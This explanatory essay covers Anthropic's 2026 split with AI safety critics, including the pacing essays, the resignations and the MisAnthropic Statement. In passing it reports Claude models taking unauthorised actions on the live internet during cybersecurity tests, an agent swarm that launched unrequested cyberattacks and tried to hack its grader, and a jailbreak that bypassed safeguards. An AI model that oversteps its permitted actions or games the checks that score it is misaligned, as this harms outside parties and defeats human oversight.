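# Anthropic's strained relationship with the AI safety community in late 2026

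## Anthropic and the AI safety community before the break

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, aiming to put safety first. For most of the time since, the people most worried about advanced AI considered it part of their community. In the autumn of 2026, some of the best known of them publicly turned against it, objecting to its pursuit of AI that can improve itself, changes in its safety commitments, its lobbying and its stock market listing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied on 30 November with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and postponed training the company's next model.

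### Who the AI safety community is

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, policy organisations, writers and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It has no formal membership or official spokesperson. Its technical researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and how to tell when they don't. Some work at universities or at independent organisations such as METR, which measures what AI models can do and reviews the risk reports that developers write. Many others work inside AI companies, including Anthropic. The policy organisations include the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that combines research with advocacy. The writers, both professional and amateur, have argued for years on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the community's thinking about Anthropic, friendly and hostile,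 appeared in long posts and comment threads. The campaigners want governments to pause or ban the most dangerous work.

People in the AI safety community are united mostly by a fear of what AI could do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as Beatrice Nolan of *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). That estimate would not be unusual among the company's critics, but they disagree with Hubinger about whether to build the technology carefully, regulate it, or stop.

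The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), an otherwise hostile article, quotes the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition, which describes combining compassion and reason to find the most effective ways to help others. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have little to do with AI. But over time the movement came to rank AI among the most neglected risks facing humanity, and its donors paid for much of the early AI safety research. Many AI safety researchers reject the effective altruist label.

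### What the fear is about

The worry centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A model that alarmed people in 2023 may therefore be unremarkable now, and a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training new ones.

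Training happens in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and other data. What it learns is stored in its weights, an enormous set of numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it and has no obligation to keep its safeguards on, so protecting the weights from theft counts as safety work. In later stages, the developer rewards some kinds of behaviour and discourages others, which turns a text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation or carry out a task.

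Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers and users intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also uses the term for how well the system keeps to human values and ethics. The two meanings can conflict when a user intends something bad. Alignment is difficult because developers reward what a model does and cannot simply read from its weights why it does it. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, wrote in September that nobody yet knows how to align such systems dependably, and that existing methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior."

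Most of the present quarrel is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then build the next ones. AI already writes code and helps run experiments at the leading companies. If each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, capabilities could grow faster than people can test them, and a flaw in one generation's aims could carry over into the next with fewer and fewer humans in a position to notice. Whoever achieved RSI first might also gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Anthropic has itself warned of these risks, and its critics regularly quote those warnings back at it.

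### How Anthropic came out of the community

The personal ties predate Anthropic. In the mid-2010s Dario Amodei, a biophysicist turned AI researcher at Google, lived in a group house with his sister Daniela, then at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a friend of Daniela's, visited often. Both Amodeis later joined OpenAI, where Dario became vice president of research and Daniela vice president of safety and policy.

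The reasons they left are fairly well established, but mixed. Several former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, the journalist Keach Hagey also found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, along with personal slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and Brockman. These conflicts do not make the concern about safety insincere, but they mean that the founding was a falling-out among colleagues as well as a stand on principle.

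Sources differ on how many people left OpenAI for Anthropic, depending on whom they count. Nolan gives seven founders. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts the two Amodeis and at least nine others, including early employees who weren't founders. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and Nolan reports that most of its other early employees also came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

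Donors to AI safety and effective altruism led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety research, led it. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for a large share of effective altruist philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2022, when it employed about 40 people, Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, led that round. FTX collapsed in fraud later that year.

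Investments from donors like Tallinn probably mattered to Anthropic more as an endorsement, which the donors could later regret, than as money it needed. Tallinn has since written that Anthropic would have found the money without him, possibly on better terms, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He thought sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit at the start, but he was unsure even of that. His stated policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

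### Doubts before 2026

Some people had withheld their support from the beginning. Wei Dai, a veteran LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favour.

Sceptics could point to the founders' own record, which included both pioneering work on safety and work that advanced the technology. When Anthropic introduced its team in 2021, it listed their earlier work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped to define the field; GPT-3, the language model that showed other companies what size alone could achieve; and the "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power.

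In 2025 a LessWrong writer made a long case based on the second half of that list. He argued that the founders had been speeding up AI since their time at OpenAI, first by scaling up its models and publishing how they did it, then by starting another competitor, and that they had used safety as the justification each time. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong and that the essay was one-sided. The argument does depend on a guess that nobody else would have scaled language models so soon, and there is no good way to check it.

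Another forum critic criticized the company's governance the same year and concluded that staff should not trust its leaders to keep their word under pressure. The critic doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of Anthropic's board, had much influence in practice. The critic also reported that early backers had left private talks believing the company would not push the frontier. By its own description, Anthropic did so in March 2024. The account of those talks relies on the memories of several listeners, including Moskovitz. Some Anthropic employees have answered that not pushing the frontier was a strategy at the time and never a commitment.

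These arguments stayed mostly on the forums. Researchers had resigned from AI companies with public warnings before, but Nolan noted in September 2026 that most of that criticism had targeted OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely escaped it.

### The events of 2026

- February: Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy on the safeguards it applies as its models grow more dangerous, and dropped a central pledge from 2023, as The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* recounts.
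- 30 July and 4 August: Anthropic, and then Britain's AI Security Institute, disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests, incidents that the company later summed up in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on the social network X, by the dating in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).
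- September: Amodei published the first pacing essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.
- 16 October: Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress.
- 18 November: a coalition that the Center for AI Safety had organised released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".
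- 19 November: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange.
- 30 November: Amodei published the second pacing essay and announced that pretraining of the next model would start at least six weeks late.

### Fortune's description of the rift

The idea of a rupture between Anthropic and its old friends in the AI safety community comes in large part from two articles Nolan wrote for *Fortune* at the end of November. The reporting in both is solid, but each contains phrases that somewhat overstate what was reported.

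For her 28 November article, Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, mainly about how its culture had held up as it grew. She reported that more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on RSI. She also quoted Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and later helped to found Guidelight AI Standards, a group that writes safety benchmarks for the industry. Adler said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed." A spokesperson replied that the company had sought to create a "race to the top" on safety, in which AI developers would compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision.

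Nolan writes that Anthropic had long counted the community "among its closest allies", and that some prominent figures in it now see the company as a threat. The history of Anthropic's staff and funding supports the first claim reasonably well, though some people, such as Wei Dai, were never persuaded. The second claim is true of the critics who have said so under their own names, but it is much harder to say how many others agree with them. Adler's remark is his impression of his acquaintances, and nobody seems to have polled the field. The MisAnthropic Statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. That count doesn't settle the question either, because the signatories include people whom nobody would have counted among Anthropic's old allies, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and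 Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development.

Two days later, the summary line of the 30 November article made a broader claim, citing "mounting criticism from the AI safety community it once counted as its closest ally", as if the whole community had turned against Anthropic. In the text, Nolan says more carefully that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, which is what the evidence supports. One version of the headline makes a similar mistake by saying that Anthropic paused the *release* of its next model, when the article describes a delay in *training* it. Anthropic is separately holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

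People who agree that AI could be catastrophic now hold three main views of Anthropic. Amodei and his supporters believe that a careful developer at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. The harshest critics believe that Anthropic is itself dangerous, and that its reputation for safety makes it more dangerous. Others think it is better than its rivals but still inadequate to the risks it is taking.

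## Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Amodei and his supporters share their critics' fear of AI. They conclude from it that people who are afraid should build the technology themselves, carefully and at the frontier. Amodei made this argument most fully in his essay of 30 November.

### The argument

The argument begins with Amodei's view that a sizable number of companies and states can build powerful AI, so any that stop leave the work to the rest. A group could remove the danger by stopping if it were the only one able to build the technology.

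Amodei then argues that the odds of disaster depend largely on the choices of the people who build AI. A developer can make it harder to use a model to create a biological weapon by installing safeguards and testing them well. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei accepts that the risk can never be zero, but he believes the right choices can make it very small. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

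A careful company can also influence what other builders do. It can publish safety methods for rivals to adopt, and it can attract researchers and customers who care about safety, which gives rivals a reason to match it. It can help the public and legislators oversee the industry by publishing what it learns about the risks, and it can lobby for rules that apply to everyone. Amodei calls this the race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, where competition pushes every company to cut corners. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

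He concludes from this that the total risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. This claim is about the whole industry, and is easy to confuse with the claim that Anthropic is safe. His conclusion could be true even if Anthropic's own work were quite dangerous, as long as the company's good influence on others outweighed the danger it added. Showing that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI would not prove it, because a careful company that changed nobody else's behaviour would only add another developer to the industry.

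### How a practice spreads, and what leading costs

Amodei's most detailed example of this influence is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they "chose Anthropic because of X." Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

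This can work even if the other companies don't share Anthropic's values, as long as they want to hire the same people. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that customers and the press sometimes exert the same kind of pressure. He thinks people underestimate it because it is scattered and mostly implicit. That also makes it hard to check. The account is Amodei's own, and he doesn't name a specific practice or rival. The pressure would probably work better for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety policy, than for those that delay a company by months.

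Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field," because a better model shows rivals what is possible and makes them work harder to catch up. He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

How serious this drawback is depends on how far ahead the company has to be. In a footnote, Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. He had put more weight on position in an October post on X, writing that the forces behind the strategy are "hugely more effective" when the company using it is at the frontier. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the post in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The two statements are compatible, since a company can be at the frontier without being first. But if a company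 slightly behind the leader can influence its rivals almost as much, Anthropic could have most of the benefit without advancing the frontier itself. The argument supports staying close to the front more strongly than it supports leading.

### The first pacing essay

Until autumn 2026, Amodei's public arguments were mostly about how to build AI. In September he added that the industry was building it too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes two developments that changed his mind.

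One was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to recursive self-improvement. He wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies should pursue it very carefully "if at all."

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The swarm also tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet,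 a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he urged every frontier company to act as if this one had happened there.

Amodei responded with a three-step plan for pacing AI development, which he distinguished from halting it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

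Amodei called the first step embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise about pace, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Anthropic committed to the step unilaterally and asked governments to require it of the other companies. By late November it had begun working with such evaluators.

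Democratic coordination comes next, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful agreements are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The difficulty is antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." This suspicion is reasonable in general, since an agreement to slow down can also protect the companies that are already ahead.

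The last step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei also demanded that Washington stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and that it act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. It is not obvious how to win a government's cooperation while trying to deny it the means to compete. Later in September, however, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

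American companies were much friendlier. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared. Amodei's supporters can take that as an example of rivals following Anthropic's lead, although the endorsements were not in themselves binding.

### Why Amodei rejects a general pause

In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," though it might seem the obvious response if AI is this dangerous and improving this quickly.

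Amodei doubts that a slowdown is feasible mostly because of China. He argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies were nine months ahead, for example, they could spend up to nine months on extra safety work before the Chinese projects overtook them. Amodei believes that being overtaken would be worse than continuing, because the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could use the resulting AI to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

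Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China carried on, but found the rest of the argument weak. Amodei does not say which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much, or for how long, and Bauschard pointed out that military power also depends on factories, energy, minerals and trained people. He also saw a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as a weapon the state can control. He feared that an overwhelming American lead would prompt Beijing to attack while it still could.

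The charge of contradiction seems a little unfair, because Amodei considers both the possibility that China loses control of its AI and the possibility that it keeps control. The complaint about measurement is harder to answer, because if the size of the American lead determines how long companies can safely slow down, someone has to be able to say how large it is.

Amodei calls a pause undesirable because it would delay the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The timing matters to him personally because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Amodei also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

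He does not regret opposing the pause that people proposed in 2023. He thought then that researchers could have done little with the extra time, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that worries researchers, so he now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair reason for changing his position, but by giving it he also concedes a good deal to the people who want a pause, since they too want time to study dangerous systems before anyone builds stronger ones.

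A week after the November essay, the gap narrowed further. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it were verifiable and global, including China, but warned against the United States delaying alone. If so, he objects to a pause mainly because he doesn't expect anyone to achieve those terms.

### The sacrifices Amodei lists

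Anthropic's defenders often cite its sacrifices as evidence that it puts safety first. Amodei did this on 21 October, replying on X to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine criticisms of the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Two were publications: a policy essay from June and the company's extensive reports on its models. The other seven involved more obvious sacrifices. Amodei acknowledged that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

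Amodei began with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a 2025 California law. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that such transparency laws should make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He recalled that AI regulation was very unpopular at the time and that supporting it was politically perilous for the company. He added that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A critic could reply that Anthropic already published much of this material, so the law placed a heavier burden on rivals that did not.

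Anthropic's strict biology filters drive away customers. Amodei says biologists joke about how much the filters block, and competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude. He defends them by citing worrying results from trials that tested how much the models could help someone make a weapon, and says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to make one. Self-protection would be another motive, since a company whose model contributed to a biological attack might not survive the scandal. But competitors run the same risk and have apparently chosen looser filters.

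Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software, in February 2026. Until June, it let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them while it built stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws. The delay is probably the most impressive item on the list, but a critic could still see it as publicity. Mike Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt in June, placed Anthropic's handling of Mythos between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and appropriate caution. He also reported that Anthropic had to shut off its newest models soon after release, after someone found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and the Trump administration put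 the models under export controls.

Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company had a lot to lose, including a $200 million contract mentioned in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Standing up to the government may also have appealed to the kind of researcher Anthropic wants to hire, and some of the damage was temporary. A LessWrong post, *Cursor is the wrong form factor versus Claude Code or Codex*, credited Mythos with helping to bring Anthropic and the White House back towards friendly terms.

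Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. It gives up their business but may gain some protection, because a Chinese developer with access to Claude could train a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic also supports export controls on AI chips. That position hurts its goodwill more than its revenue, and Anthropic has become more isolated in holding it, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls. A critic could most easily find another motive for Anthropic's support of export controls, because keeping chips from Chinese developers also holds back some of its competitors.

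Finally, Anthropic contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. This is an enormous gift for a company of its value, and its existing shareholders bear the cost. But Amodei cited it soon after it was made and a month before the stock market listing, when Anthropic had good reason to look generous.

Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that the company gave up a lot in making these decisions and does not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme." But he thinks other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of them. That seems about right. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will, at least sometimes, give up money and advantage for safety.

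Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months is weaker evidence for the race to the top, which depends on rivals finding that they do better by copying Anthropic. A rival that watched the delay, and then saw a Chinese developer nearly catch up, would have little commercial reason to do the same. The more a safety measure hurts a developer's business, the more Anthropic needs legislation to get rivals to adopt it.

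### Whether a chief executive should set the pace

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's role in deciding any of this. Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, he will revise them when they get in the company's way, and he supports regulation only where it gives Anthropic an advantage.

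Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators invited in by a company have no such power behind them. He also expected poorly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, which he had seen advertise entry-level positions at around $400,000 a year. If the industry paid them as well as its own staff, they would depend on the companies they were judging. He thought the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until both collapsed.

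Amodei's proposals answer part of this. In his June essay, three months before Karpf wrote, he asked for binding regulation modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether aircraft are safe to fly. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. In September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he proposed legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Karpf was therefore wrong to say that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. If Congress did everything Amodei has asked for, he would have less control over Anthropic's pace than he has now.

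Karpf is more convincing about who writes the rules. Anthropic is still proposing the terms of its own regulation, and what it sends to Congress can be more modest than what Amodei publishes. In October, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained why the draft bill the company had circulated did not include everything it wanted. He said the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

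Hélène Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the frontier labs and national governments. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and gives public deliberation as one reason to slow down. But his proposals would give the state the power to block a model.

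## The case that Anthropic is a danger and not an ally

The people who have broken with Anthropic think nobody should now build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, because nobody knows how to control it and the public has not consented to the risk. They therefore reject Amodei's question of who should build it and how fast, which rests on his belief that somebody will. In their view, good intentions do not excuse a company that builds it anyway, and a reputation for safety makes matters worse by making the race look respectable and attracting gifted people who might otherwise have stayed out.

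The objection to building superintelligence applies to every frontier company. The claim that Anthropic's reputation causes extra harm is more unusual and much harder to prove.

### Holly Elmore on the "good" company

Holly Elmore argues at length in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic is a danger and not an ally. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and her title adapts the Roman senator Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage. People kept asking her why she attacked Anthropic when there were worse companies. She answers that Anthropic does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and also does harm of its own.

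She calls the added harm safetywashing, by which she means that Anthropic has persuaded people that the right developer could build superintelligence safely, which nobody knows to be true. She also thinks Anthropic's reputation for responsibility makes it harder to win support for regulating any AI company, because many people hesitate to oppose an industry unless all of it is bad.

Elmore also blames Amodei for two excuses that she says the whole industry has adopted. The first, that researchers can only make AI safe by building it, let idealistic young effective altruists do ordinary work on making models more powerful with a clear conscience. The second is that a responsible developer crowds out irresponsible ones. Elmore objects that this accounts for what rivals would do without Anthropic but leaves out what Anthropic could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

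This is probably her best point. Amodei compares the world as it is with one that has no Anthropic, while Elmore compares it with one in which the same people put their talent and influence into stopping the race. Nobody can test either comparison, but it is easier for Anthropic to look good in Amodei's. But a group that had never built a frontier model would have had far less money, and legislators might have been less interested in what it said.

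There is some evidence that Anthropic draws people from the AI safety community. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, full-time in 2019. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes his move to help design Claude's character. But he went to work on how the model behaves, and Elmore is mainly worried about people who make models more capable.

Amodei's claim that responsible practices win recruits fits Elmore's argument better. She could reply that the practices help Anthropic recruit staff for the race. The strength of that reply depends largely on where those people would have gone otherwise. An engineer who would have joined OpenAI adds little to the industry's total effort by choosing Anthropic, but one who would have gone into policy work adds a good deal. According to Amodei, at least some recruits had turned down other companies.

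Elmore's account of the company's ambitions is much weaker. She believes that Amodei and Holden Karnofsky planned from the start to carry out a "pivotal act", a term coined by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, for using superintelligence to prevent everyone else from building it. Elmore thinks Anthropic meant to become the favoured developer of the American national security establishment and then to control the world through Claude. She presents this as her own reading and cites no document. She also treats the clash with the Pentagon as a preview of a company that can defy an elected government, but a company whose plan depended on the Pentagon's favour would have had good reason to avoid that clash.

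### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September Coxon made a similar complaint from inside the company. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. As Nolan reported, he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

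Coxon was describing the theory that Amodei defends, as someone who had worked under it. He complained that his colleagues' confidence in their own responsibility kept them racing, but he did not accuse them of ignorance or bad faith. The news reports of his posts mention no hidden incident or secret document, so his testimony is mostly about attitudes. It is still worth something because few people have done this kind of work at both companies.

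The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and that some developers thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He denied that such fears were a marketing stunt. He asked researchers at AI companies, including his former colleagues, whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

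Two colleagues who had not resigned backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He said the risk from current models was low, but he was worried about what recursive self-improvement (RSI) might lead to. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

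Their alarm was not unusual at Anthropic. In July, employees of frontier companies published a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and 533 of the 1,134 people who had signed it by 28 July worked at Anthropic. The fear did not begin with Anthropic, either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company when he left. They disagree with him about whether a frightened person does more good inside the company or outside it.

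In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of this missed Coxon's point. He had already granted that Anthropic's staff understood the risks, and having some of the best safeguards in a reckless industry would not make a company responsible. The spokesperson came closer to answering him by saying that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models together.

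Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and noted that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. In Britain, Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. He said that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw marketing hype before a stock market listing, but that governments had to step in either way. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's posts, and that the heads of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

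Coxon's warning complicates Elmore's argument. The warning carried weight partly because he had worked at the company best known for safety, and because people who still worked there confirmed it. At least for that week, Anthropic's worried employees made the race look less respectable.

### The MisAnthropic Statement, claim by claim

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In the announcement the centre said it had "joined" a coalition, but a week later its newsletter credited the centre with leading the effort. The three-sentence statement contains several separate claims. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarised the three charges the centre made in support of it: that Anthropic warns about RSI while selling it to investors as a core advantage, that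 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

**Anthropic warns about RSI "yet races to build it first".** *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June the company asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

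The evidence of racing is also fairly strong. The fullest list is in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It begins with a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, in which Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching." In 2026 the company wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its prospectus disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code, and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Eight days before the Institute's statement appeared, Anthropic had amended the prospectus to say that it had met the definition, based on what it expected of future models.

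The institute overstates one item, crediting METR with evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of RSI has nearly doubled the speed of AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic's own models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. That finding is alarming, but it doesn't cover the whole field.

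Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces" by warning of extinction in public while boasting to investors in private. That was a reasonable description of the 2023 pitch, but it doesn't fit the prospectus, a public document in which the company both promoted its use of AI to build AI and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic's conduct may contradict its warnings, but by 2026 the company was not hiding that.

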